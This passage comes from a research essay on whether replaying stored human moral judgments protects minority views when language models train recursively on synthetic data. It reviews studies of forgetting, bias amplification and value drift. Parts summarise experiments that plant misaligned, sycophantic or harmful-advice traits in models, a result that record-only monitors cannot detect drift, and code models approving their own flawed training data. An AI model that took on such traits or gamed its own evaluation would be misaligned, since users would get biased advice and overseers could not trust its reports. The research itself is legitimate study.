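where D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters apart from p are constants for each kind of text. In this formula, replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + Bp times larger would. With their constants, 1 percent replay is equivalent to a model 92 times larger when the new text is mathematics, but only about 4 times larger when it is Wikipedia. The first term of the formula falls by 96 percent for mathematics and by about half for Wikipedia. Bethune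 and colleagues explain that new data unlike the old cause more forgetting and benefit most from replay. Synthetic moral advice probably resembles human moral writing more than mathematics resembles web text, so the smaller benefit may be the better guide.

Newer work suggests that replay can even help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing general web text into fine-tuning let small models learn as much from their specialised data as they would have from up to 1.87 times as much data without replay. In models with 8 billion parameters, replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percent on web navigation and by 2 percent on questions in Basque. Developers may therefore be able to keep replaying human text without sacrificing new skills. But *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that replay during continued pretraining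 doesn't replace early exposure to specialised data, which is a reason to include human moral text from the start.

In most of these experiments, the researchers had a huge supply of old text. One percent of 200 billion tokens is 2 billion, and Kotha and Liang drew fresh samples of general text instead of repeating earlier ones. A developer with 30,000 human moral examples would have to reuse them constantly.

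Another reason not to apply the 1 percent figure to moral disputes is that old and new data can contradict each other. A model with enough capacity can learn German without losing English, because predicting one well doesn't require predicting the other badly. But if human and synthetic verdicts differ on the same question, no model can match both. The loss is lowest at a weighted blend of the two, as in the regression example of Dohmatob and colleagues, so a small replay share leaves the model close to the synthetic verdicts however long it trains. A replay share that prevents most forgetting may therefore do little to correct a systematic tilt in the synthetic verdicts, beyond guaranteeing every view a minimum share of the training mixture.

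### Replay without any human data

Language models can also generate their own replay data. Before each new task, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of a small model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. The model then learned addition, reversing digits, sorting and a second kind of addition in sequence without forgetting any of them. In a larger test, they trained a model with 205 million parameters on educational web pages and then fine-tuned it on mathematics. Replaying text the model had generated protected its earlier abilities about as well as replaying the original web pages.

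This is useful when the original data are unavailable, but it preserves the model's earlier predictions, including any narrowing that has already happened, rather than the human text and judgments.

Replaying human text can have the same limitation, depending on how the developer computes the loss. With ordinary next-token training, the model learns to predict the words that people wrote. Marek and colleagues got better results by penalizing changes in the model's predictions for the replayed text. They taught a small Llama model from Meta to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They didn't have the model's original training data, so they replayed another collection of text. Next-token training on that collection made forgetting worse, while the penalty almost eliminated it. They suggest that next-token training made the model learn unfamiliar text, while the penalty only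 kept its predictions stable.

So the penalty, though better at preventing forgetting, may be worse at keeping a model close to what people write and judge. If a developer applies it to human moral stories, it discourages changes to the model's predictions about them, even where those predictions were wrong. To pull the model towards what people wrote, the developer has to use the human words or verdicts as the training target.

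Replay also requires spare capacity. Even with a penalty on self-generated text, a 6-million-parameter model that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter couldn't improve its Spanish without losing some English, while a same-sized model that had trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could.

### Text, verdicts and the full tally

A developer could replay essays and forum posts, a single verdict on each case, or the full distribution of verdicts on each case. Each constrains a different part of the model's behaviour.

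Replaying moral text trains a model to predict how people argue. It doesn't directly train the advice the model gives in conversation, and a model can behave differently in the two settings. Marek and colleagues showed this by accident when they prompted a Llama chat model with only the marker that opens a document. The model produced text like that on the web, including the start of a medical paper and an account of the origins of Cinderella. Its chat training had not removed its ability to continue ordinary documents.

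A model could similarly keep a low loss on human text by continuing a forum thread about the son with human-like arguments on both sides, yet condemn him whenever a user asks for advice. InstructGPT is indirect evidence, since replaying web text restored some of its reading skills but barely affected how raters judged its answers. Ouyang and colleagues had raters record whether an answer expressed a moral judgment, but such answers were too rare to compare the models on that measure.

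Replaying verdicts in the format in which users ask questions constrains the advice more directly, but a majority verdict removes the dissenters. Let q be the probability that the model says "permissible" about the son. If the developer stores only the majority's "wrong", the loss is

−log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0. If the developer stores the full tally of 20 to 80, the loss is

−0.2 × log q − 0.8 × log(1 − q)

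which is lowest at q = 0.2. Suppose the model's share of "permissible" answers falls from 20 percent to 2 percent. The loss on the tally rises from 0.50 to 0.80, so replay pushes the model back. The loss on the majority verdict falls from 0.22 to 0.02, so replaying it pushes the minority view out faster. The verdict is human in both cases.

Storing one randomly chosen person's verdict for each case is less harmful than storing the majority's. Across many similar cases, about a fifth of the stored verdicts would still be "permissible", and a model could learn that proportion if it didn't memorise each case. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money. Where they measured agreement, raters agreed 73 percent of the time, about the rate expected if raters split 84 to 16 on every comparison. They recognise that more labels per example could show where people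 disagree, and that the average preference may be the wrong target when an answer mainly affects a minority.

The full tally also has limits. It records no reasons, and a model could match it by condemning the son in four conversations and excusing him in the fifth. Its advice would represent the public accurately overall but mislead each user about how much people disagree. A developer could instead use the tally to train the model to describe the split, and human text to train it to explain the reasons on each side.

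### Two rules that fit every stored case

Even a model that reproduces every stored verdict can reach new conclusions about cases outside the store. Consider two rules about deception. One permits deceiving people when it benefits them. The other permits it when they would approve once they found out. The human verdicts in this invented store fit both:

| Case | Benefits the person deceived? | Would they approve? | Human verdict |
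|---|---|---|---|
| Friends hide a surprise party | Yes | Yes | Permissible |
| A guide calms a panicking hiker with a false story | Yes | Yes | Permissible |
| A seller conceals a fault in a car | No | No | Wrong |
| A man lies to get a loan he won't repay | No | No | Wrong |

Suppose a daughter hides medicine in her father's food after he has refused to take it. The medicine helps him, but he would object if he knew. The rule about benefit permits hiding the medicine and the rule about approval forbids it, but nothing in the store settles which rule the model should follow.

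Continued training can move a model from one rule to the other without affecting its stored verdicts. Let a simple model compute

score = w₁ × benefit + w₂ × approval

where each input is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and a positive score means "permissible". With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, the stored cases score +4 or −4, all correctly, and the daughter's deception scores −2, which means "wrong". Suppose synthetic advice then gradually changes the weights to w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1. The stored cases still score +4 or −4. The daughter's deception now scores +2, so the model permits it.

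Replay can't prevent this change, whatever its share of the training data. Benefit and approval are equal in every stored case, so a replay step shifts both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. Thousands more such cases wouldn't help, but even one human verdict on a case where benefit and approval conflict would. A store of human judgments therefore has to include cases where plausible rules lead to different verdicts.

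Real models have far more than two weights, but similar results occur in experiments. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models performed about equally well on data like their training data but differently under conditions that simulated real use. In the cheese experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, two models trained on the same conversations applied different values to new subjects.

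### Keeping some judgments out of training

Checking whether the model still agrees with the stored human judgments is a poor way to detect drift in the rest of its behaviour, because training has pushed the model to agree with those judgments.

In *Repeated Augmented Rehearsal*, Zhang, Bifet and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on one task, stored 100 of its images, and replayed them repeatedly while the model learned a second task. Afterwards the loss was 2.1 on the stored images and 7.9 on other images from the first task. Verwimp and colleagues also found that models overfit the replayed examples, although replay still gave much better results than training without it. So replay can be worth doing even when the replayed examples no longer work as a test.

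These were image models with very small buffers, but repeated training on human preference judgments can cause the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model for only one pass over its comparisons, because further passes quickly made it worse at predicting other comparisons.

A moral training loop could involve far more repetition. If each round uses 3 million examples with a 10 percent replay share, and the developer has 30,000 human examples, the model sees each one about ten times a round and 100 times over ten rounds. A higher replay share counteracts a systematic tilt more strongly but also increases the repetition. Zhang and colleagues reduced overfitting by randomly altering the images in ways that didn't change what they showed. Rewording moral cases might help too, but a small change in wording can alter the right verdict, and if a model does the rewording, it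 adds synthetic text to the human data.

The developer therefore needs to keep some human judgments out of training. The verdicts on a case and any retellings of it should all go in the same set, training or test. Otherwise the model could learn the answer from one person's vote and pass the test on another's. Most *Scruples* anecdotes have too few votes for a single case to show reliably whether a minority share has changed, so the test should average over many cases.

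Holding out all the judgments of some raters can also help. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of raters in the held-out group 69.6 percent. The small gap suggests that the models generalized across these raters, but testing on similar contractors can't reveal views that none of them hold.

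Held-out judgments also lose their independence if developers use them to choose which model to keep each round. The model never trains on them, but the developers are selecting models that happen to do well on those cases. Developers can avoid this by keeping a separate set that nobody consults until the final check.

A random sample of the stored cases would still miss the change from approval to benefit. The held-out cases would have the same pattern as the others, so the model would pass before and after its rule changed. More generally, Li and colleagues prove that a monitor that reads only the record can't reliably detect drift if a system that has drifted and one that hasn't can leave identical records. The test must therefore include new kinds of cases in which plausible rules give different answers, such as the daughter's hidden medicine, with human verdicts that no model has trained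 on.

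## Experiments on values carried across training rounds

No published study seems to have trained language models for several rounds on moral text or verdicts, with and without the original human judgments, and measured what happened to minority views. A limited search of preprints found none, but it could have missed a small or very recent one. The closest evidence comes from studies of other things a model can pass to its successor, such as a personality trait, a political lean, a stereotype or a writing style.

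Such tendencies grow in some of these studies but not in others. The result depends largely on whether each round restarts from the same initial model or continues training the latest one.

### Seven traits under imitation

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a model's tendencies strengthen when it trains on its own outputs. They studied seven traits: misalignment (such as giving harmful advice), misanthropy, sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical, gushing tone they call "bliss", and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They planted each trait by training an ordinary model on a small set of model-written examples. In the chat experiments, the resulting model answered requests for advice about work, health and practical decisions, and they trained the next model on its answers. They used no human-written examples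 in any round.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the answers from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if any model from the fourth round onwards scored at least 15 points above the model with the planted trait. They chose 15 points to stay above the random variation between runs.

The experiments tested two kinds of imitation. Chat models learned from their predecessors' answers, and base models, which have only gone through pretraining, learned from documents their predecessors wrote. Every round restarted from the initial model. In the document experiments, 12 of 270 runs (about 4 percent) amplified a trait. Otherwise, traits mostly faded or stayed about as strong as before.

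The exceptions, in which a trait grew, did not reproduce reliably. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. The growth seen with 24 examples never recurred in ten repeat runs that used the same planted model and different random numbers. For sycophancy, growth recurred in five of ten repeat runs. When a trait grew, the text usually deteriorated, and the most optimistic model wrote little except lucky emojis.

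This result is reassuring about harmful traits but less so about minority moral views, because the threshold only detects growth. A run in which a trait disappeared counts the same as one in which it survived intact. If the trait were a moral view held by a fifth of people, its fading would be the loss we are worried about. For minority views, the more relevant finding is that the bliss trait held steady when each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, in some runs for at least 20 rounds. Imitation can apparently preserve a tendency for many rounds if there is enough text.

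### Preference training and the moving reference

Roe and colleagues found reliable amplification under direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour one answer over another without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the standard loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))])

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current model and a fixed reference model assign to an answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how strongly training discourages departures from the reference model.

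In the main version of the experiment, the latest model wrote the preferred answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. This imitates users who always prefer the newest version. Each round continued training from the latest model, which also became the new reference.

At the start of a round, the current model and the reference are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is the same as for a model with no preference. Training therefore pushes the model further from its starting point even if it already shows the trait strongly. The penalty doesn't accumulate either, because it measures distance from the previous round's model, not the initial one. Ferbach and colleagues found a similar problem, in which the effective penalty weakens as rounds of selection add up.

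Superstitious optimism and bliss rose from round to round in many settings, and in some runs became extreme. The answers mostly stayed coherent, although in a representative run sentences were much shorter by the fourth round. At first, the range of likely next words widened as the trait grew. A developer who monitored only how varied a model's wording was could therefore miss a systematic shift in its outlook.

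When Roe and colleagues restarted each round from the initial model, amplification mostly disappeared. It occurred only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and it stopped after the second round.

Restarting retains human data indirectly. If w₀ stands for the initial model's weights, then

restart: w_n = w₀ + change learned in round n

continuation: w_n = w₀ + change learned in round 1 + … + change learned in round n

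The initial model learned much of what its weights, w₀, contain from human writing. With restarts, every model is only one round of training away from w₀, so even the runs without human examples had some human influence. But restarting also brings back any bias in the initial model. Roe and colleagues planted traits that the initial model mostly lacked, so each restart worked against those traits. If the initial model already undercounted the people who excuse the son, each restart would bring back that undercount.

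### A political lean that the model already had

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, studied a bias of this second kind. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American political articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then trained the model further on continuations it had written, and repeated this for ten generations. A separate classifier labelled each synthetic article as left, centre or right.

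Without human data, the articles leaned further right with each generation and became less coherent. The researchers then tried accumulation and preservation, their term for a 10 percent replay of the human articles. Both largely prevented the decline in quality and reduced the rightward shift. At generation 10, the classifier labelled 41.89 percent of the articles right-leaning under preservation and 42.7 percent under accumulation. Both figures are still about nine percentage points above the one third in the human collection.

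In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues started with articles from centrist outlets only. Keeping human data again prevented collapse, but the share of centre-leaning output rose from 72.9 percent to 88.2 percent over ten generations. In 2024 they concluded that keeping human data mitigated both collapse and bias amplification. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that bias amplification persists even without model collapse.

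I read the second experiment differently. Every stored article came from a centrist outlet, so a model that wrote 88 percent centrist text was closer to its human data than one that wrote 73 percent. If the goal was to match the stored articles, replay may have worked. The result is a problem only if we wanted the model to represent a wider public than those articles did. A developer who replays moral verdicts from one forum would have to choose between the same two goals.

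The study also includes a simulation that isolates the effect of a systematic bias. A model starts with a biased curve whose mean is 0.6, then learns from data whose true mean is 0.5, giving more weight to points that its existing curve makes likely. The numbers can be read as moral ratings from 0 (never permissible) to 1 (always permissible). If the weights equal the height of the previous curve, a hand calculation gives means of 0.571, 0.583 and 0.591 for the first three estimates, while the standard deviation falls from 0.22 in the true ratings to 0.10 in the third estimate. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern, with the curves moving towards 0.6 and becoming narrower. When they removed the weighting, the estimates stayed close to the true curve for ten generations.

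Wang and colleagues also looked for separate causes inside GPT-2. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that correlated with political bias, and 1,033 had weights that correlated with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 that unrelated groups of those sizes would share by chance. Wang and colleagues take this limited overlap as evidence that different neurons drive political bias and poor text quality. The overlap fits the idea that bias and quality can change independently, but it doesn't identify a dedicated set of neurons for either.

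### Stereotypes with and without restarts

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared restarting and continuation for a bias that came from human text. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then trained it on biographies it had generated, discarding each synthetic set after one round.

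Both versions of the process used some human text. In one, every synthetic biography began with the first 30 tokens of a human one. In the other, the model saw three human biographies in its prompt before writing. Neither version replayed complete human biographies alongside synthetic ones, so the study can't show what effect replay would have had.

The main measure reflects how differently a model recognises the professions of men and women, with a higher score meaning a larger gap. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent. With continuation, the results were:

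| Round | Gap, human openings | MMLU, human openings | Gap, human examples in prompt | MMLU, human examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After human text only | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 |

In the first round, the gap grew while general knowledge barely changed, at least when the model continued human openings. Proskurina and colleagues call this early increase in bias "fairness collapse". They report that synthetic data increased bias in all four of their settings, including the two that used restarts. By contrast, the planted traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments rarely grew when each round restarted.

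The last two columns show that relying on one measure can mislead. The gap almost returned to its level after human training, but by then the model scored no better than guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80 to 72 percent. A model can look fairer because it does worse for everyone. Similarly, a model that gave random moral verdicts would "permit" and "condemn" equally often, and could appear to have recovered a minority view.

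Human data weren't neutral here either. Before any synthetic training, the human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.32 to 13.18.

### Human text in a shared pool

In Liu and Han (2026), *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, eight small models trained on one another's text for five generations, each restarting from its own base weights every generation. When all eight contributed equally, common words such as "the" and "of" still fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, so restarts don't prevent every kind of change. The study measured style and did not directly test values.

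Liu and Han mainly wanted to know what happens when one model, Microsoft's Phi-2, writes most of the shared text. Even when Phi-2 wrote 90 percent of the pool, the other models moved no closer to its writing than they did when every model contributed equally. The group also drifted more slowly, ending 2.5 to 2.7 generations behind the group with equal shares.

In other groups, human web text and books made up a quarter or half of the pool, with new excerpts each generation. In the matching group without human text, Phi-2 wrote half the pool. After five generations, the group with a quarter human text was 0.7 generations behind this group, and the group with half human text was 1.7 generations behind. Both changed in almost the same way as the models without human text.

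This is the most direct evidence that human text slows drift rather than preventing it, but five generations are too few to settle the matter. Take the earlier calculation of a mild tilt, in which each model writes a minority verdict at 90 percent of its rate in the training data:

| Share of "permissible" in the training data | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 14.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% |
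| Replay, 10% human | 15.6% | 14.6% | 10.7% |

At round 5, replay appears to have delayed the decline by one round. By round 20, replay has nearly reached a permanent floor of 10.5 percent, while replacement is still falling towards zero. Researchers who stopped the experiment at round 5 could easily mistake the floor for a delay.

Liu and Han ran the human-text conditions only once. Compared with the group with equal shares, a 90 percent share for Phi-2 slowed the drift about as much as half human text did. So slower drift alone doesn't show that human authorship made the difference.

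### New human data from the people who stayed

Taori and Hashimoto give a reason to expect a limit. In their model, m new human-labelled examples and k model-labelled ones join an accumulating pool each round. If training adds at most δ to the bias in the data, total amplification never exceeds

(m + k) / m × δ

The limit is 2δ if half of the new examples are human, and 10δ if a tenth are. With a δ of two percentage points, the second limit would allow a shift of 20 points, enough to eliminate the defenders of the son.

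The bound assumes that new human labels always follow the original distribution, an assumption that can fail when a developer collects labels from users. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, study systems in which a model affects the data it is later trained on. For example, a model that serves one group badly will get fewer queries from that group. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* cites 2026 work showing that this feedback, together with retraining on synthetic data, can systematically amplify preference bias.

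Fresh data could quickly become unrepresentative if users who disagree with the model leave. Suppose 20 percent of an advice service's users excuse the son, and the model gives verdicts in proportion to its current users' views. Each round, the service loses a tenth of the users who receive a verdict they disagree with, and nobody joins. After ten rounds, the minority's share of users has fallen from 20 to about 11 percent, even though every label still comes from a person and the model matches its remaining users' views exactly. Judgments that the developer stored before launch would represent the original public better than the latest feedback.

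### How the training method changes the effect of human opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how closely a model's opinions match the mixture of human opinions it trains on. They didn't run a recursive loop, but a loop would repeat this process. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0 to 100 percent.

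When most of the training answers came from one group, models sided with that group on the questions covered in training even more often than its share of the answers implied. The effect remained when the researchers used the model's full probabilities instead of its top answer, but letting the model reason before answering reduced it. On questions outside the training sets, the models' opinions also shifted with the mixture of groups, but less. Another round of training on such a model's answers would presumably start from a more uneven mixture.

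Human data can correct a model's existing preference, but the result depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues trained 11 versions of Llama whose preferences ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. Further imitation training on a roughly balanced set brought every version back to the middle. With DPO, a balanced set left the models close to where they had started, and the more extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle. Some training sequences that used reinforcement learning couldn't restore balance with any mixture of answers.

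A 50 percent replay share may affect two training pipelines quite differently. Stored moral verdicts would probably influence a model more if it were trained to imitate them as answers than if it were trained to compare them in pairs, although imitation also exaggerated imbalances more than some of the other methods did.

The study also found that models passed their preferences to smaller models through training data that contained no explicit opinion questions. Cutting only the synthetic text about morality may therefore not be enough to protect human moral views, because synthetic text on other subjects could carry the same preferences.

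### Why the results differ

| Study | Human data after the first round | Where each round starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | None | Initial model | Planted traits mostly persist or fade |
| Roe and colleagues, continual DPO | None | Latest model | Planted traits grow |
| Wang and colleagues, balanced articles | 10% replay or accumulation | Latest model | Less collapse and less rightward shift |
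| Wang and colleagues, centrist articles | 10% replay | Latest model | No collapse, but a growing centrist share |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Openings or examples in prompts | Either | Gender bias grows |
| Liu and Han | None, or 25–50% new text | Each model's base weights | Style drifts, more slowly with human text |

Much of this disagreement can be explained by where the tendency came from. Roe and colleagues used a few model-written examples to plant traits that the initial model mostly lacked. GPT-2's political lean and Qwen's gender stereotypes were there from the start or came from human text. Restarting from the initial model counteracts a planted trait but restores an original one. Most biases against minority moral views are probably original, because they would come from pretraining or from the usual preference for agreeable answers. The reassuring results on restarts may therefore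 not apply to them.

How a model generates its training text also matters. In the main GPT-2 experiment, the model always chose the most likely next token, which is an obvious source of bias. Taori and Hashimoto found that toxicity and repetition grew when language models' outputs were fed back into training, and that sampling was considerably more stable than beam search. They stabilised beam search by making the model overfit its training data. When Wang and colleagues tried overfitting, it reduced bias only in the early generations and made the text worse.

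Model size may contribute, since Roe and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, far more than GPT-2 has. But the studies also differ in almost every other way, so we can't separate the effect of size.

Some of the measures are unreliable once text degrades. The political classifier can only label repetitive fragments as left, centre or right. It gave one such article a 99.6 percent probability of being centrist, though the researchers judged it closer to the right than the left. Perplexity is also misleading, because it fell in GPT-2 as the text became repetitive and therefore easy to predict. It also fell in the experiments by Proskurina and colleagues, who measured it on each round's own training data. The GPT-2 runs with human data are easier to interpret because their text stayed coherent.

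### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with several hundred moral cases, each with a full tally of human verdicts and some of the reasons people gave. The test should use more than one collection of cases, because *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) reports that properties of the training data affect both the size and direction of drift.

Five treatments of the data would cover the main possibilities:

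- replacement of all earlier data by the latest model's outputs
- accumulation of everything
- replay of stored human data at 10 percent
- replay of the first model's outputs at 10 percent
- 10 percent new human judgments every round

The fourth serves as a control. If old model outputs protect minority views as well as human judgments do, the benefit comes from keeping early data, regardless of whether people or a model produced it. For the fifth, researchers could collect all the judgments at the beginning and release a new portion each round, so that the model could not influence who answers.

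Each treatment should run both with restarts and with continuation, and under both imitation and preference training, which makes 20 conditions. Roe and colleagues saw results disappear when they changed only the random numbers, so each condition needs perhaps five repetitions, for 100 chains in total. Their document experiments alone used 270 chains, so 100 is feasible with small models, though running 20 rounds per chain would take a lot of compute with large ones.

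The hardest part is separating the effect of the stored human judgments from that of the human writing behind the initial weights. Researchers could choose cases on which the two disagree. Suppose people excuse an act 20 percent of the time, but the initial model excuses it 5 percent of the time. Restarting from the initial weights would then move the model's rate towards 5 percent, while replaying the human judgments would move it towards 20. Without such cases, either the stored judgments or the initial weights could explain a stable result.

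The main measure would be the probability the model gives to the minority verdict when a user asks for advice, averaged over cases it never trained on. Researchers can get this from the model's probabilities for "permissible" and "wrong", without using a judge. They should report rare and common minority views separately. To distinguish tilt from random loss, they should compare the average change across repetitions with how much the change varies between them. They should also check that the text remains coherent and that the minority's reasons still appear when the prompt doesn't mention them.

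Reasons are harder to score than verdicts, and using a model to score them is risky. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that two Llama models initially had a strong bias against human-written summaries, and that fine-tuning on human data reduced this bias the most. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026), code models approved their own training data, and in the clearest failure the approval scores rose while the code became less correct. Human raters should therefore score a sample of the moral arguments without knowing which condition produced them. Any model that scores the rest should come from outside the training loop and stay fixed throughout.

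The competing explanations predict different results:

| If this is true | Expected result with human replay | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Human data hold a minority view in place | Its share levels off and stays level | Replay flattens while replacement keeps falling |
| Human data only delay its loss | Its share keeps falling, a few rounds late | Replay at round 20 resembles replacement at an earlier round |
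| Restarting matters more than stored data | Little benefit when every round restarts | Restarts and continuation differ under every data treatment |
| Any early data would do | The same as replaying the first model's outputs | The human and placebo treatments match |

More than one of these could be true. For instance, replaying human data might keep a model's values from eroding past a certain point under imitation training, but only delay the erosion under continual preference training.

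## What the stored human record can and cannot supply

Even perfect replay would keep a model close only to the human views the developer has stored. That record may leave out many groups, some of its newer text may come from models, and all of it gets older while people keep changing their minds.

### Models that start out narrower than people

Even before any training loop begins, language models can express a narrower range of moral views than people do. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on dilemmas posted to r/AmITheAsshole between July and December 2024. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's jargon, and kept only rewrites that the same model didn't recognise as coming from the forum in any of three attempts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma. Each judgment has a verdict,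 "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a written reason.

The researchers asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. OpenAI's models missed the human share by about 25 percentage points on average, and a panel that pooled the models missed it by 22. Where at least 90 percent of people agreed, the models came close to the human share. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for the panel. On these dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". The models were therefore too lenient, and a developer can't know the direction of such a bias without measuring it.

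A gap of this size can remove more disagreement than many rounds of random loss. Suppose people split evenly on whether a case is acceptable, and a model calls it acceptable 84 percent of the time. Once the model's verdicts replace the human ones, the chance that two random verdicts differ falls from 50 percent to 27 percent. Random sampling at 100 verdicts a round would take about 60 rounds to reduce it that much.

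The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values with the help of a language model and human reviewers. Each group's ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both groups, so the models mostly used values that people also hold, but they rarely used the many less common ones, such as inclusivity and child welfare. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions, against 5.5 percent of people's.

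Part of the gap in verdicts may come from the method, since people judged the original posts and the models judged rewrites that could have lost important details. But the result still suggests that including human text in the training data isn't enough. Russo and colleagues point out that language models train extensively on Reddit, including this forum, so the human arguments were probably in the training data. The models still didn't give verdicts in the same proportions as people did.

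Some of the missing variety may be recoverable. Russo and colleagues counted how often people invoked each value on a given topic, drew sets of values at those rates, and told the model to judge each dilemma by one of those sets. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5. The 5-point gap looks too small, because even if people split evenly and a model matched them perfectly, 32 answers would miss the human share by about seven points on average by chance. The researchers also drew the value sets from the same collection of human reasons they used in the test. Still, the improvement suggests that models can produce a wider range of judgments when a human record guides the prompts.

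### A tilt that several models share

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a bias that combining outputs from different companies' models would not cancel out. The researchers took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, each with two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these values under four headings: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection.

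GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash then chose between the options. Each value's score was the average of its winning rates against the other three:

R_i = (R_ij + R_ik + R_il) / 3

A score above 0.5 means the model usually chose that value over the alternatives. Benevolence and connection scored lowest in all three models, and exploration and growth scored significantly higher. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5 percent of choices unchanged.

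Chen and colleagues did not compare these choices with human ones, so the study shows that the models lean the same way but not that people would choose differently. It is also unclear how the choices relate to the reasons a model gives. Russo and colleagues found that care made up 12.7 percent of the models' value mentions but only 3.9 percent of people's. The two studies used different dilemmas and mostly different models, but together they suggest that a model could mention care often and still advise against it.

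### Whose verdicts the main datasets contain

Replaying human verdicts in their original proportions restores only the balance of opinion among the people who gave them. The subreddit has over 22 million subscribers, but Russo and colleagues note that it favours people who are online, expressive and comfortable discussing their private lives in public. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the judgments in the Commonsense Norm Bank behind Delphi came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States.

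Neither group is a good substitute for the American public, let alone the world. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of US adults. It used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few kinds, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Most models gave more weight than the public did to the foundations liberals emphasise and less to those conservatives emphasise. At every major company, larger and more capable models differed more from the public. The study used only one human sample, but this finding is a reason not to expect the gap to close as models improve.

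Differences between countries may shrink even more. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, used answers from 55 countries to 19 World Values Survey questions on subjects such as divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes. To get a model's rating for a country, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to opposite statements, for example that abortion there is "always justifiable" or "never justifiable". On a scale from −1 to 1, the survey ratings had a variance of 0.075, while those of the five models compared had variances between 0.004 and 0.021.

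Those figures are rough, because a difference in probabilities isn't equivalent to a survey rating. The models were also small and old, with fewer than 800 million parameters. More convincing evidence of a problem is that the models' ratings didn't vary more on questions where countries disagreed more, although 19 questions are too few to detect a weak relationship.

Mohammadi and colleagues recorded "don't know" and missing survey answers as zero on a scale that otherwise ran from 1 to 10. This makes a country look more disapproving if many of its people decline to answer. A developer who stores moral judgments also has to decide how to record such answers, and a model trained on a record that leaves out the undecided will learn that everyone has a firm view.

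Weighting can correct some imbalances. Suppose a community makes up 20 percent of the public but supplied only 300 of a developer's 30,000 moral examples. Counting each of those examples 20 times, and each of the others about 0.8 times, would restore the balance. The usual measure of how much information remains is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weighted collection is about as informative about average opinion as 6,500 examples from a balanced sample, but the community's views still rest on 300 examples. If one in 100 of its members holds a particular view, about three examples express it, and a model that sees them 20 times as often may simply memorise them. Weighting also can't help a group that isn't in the record. The developer would have to collect new judgments from that group, but it is becoming harder to tell whether people wrote them.

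### Human in name only

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with snapshots going back to 2019. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

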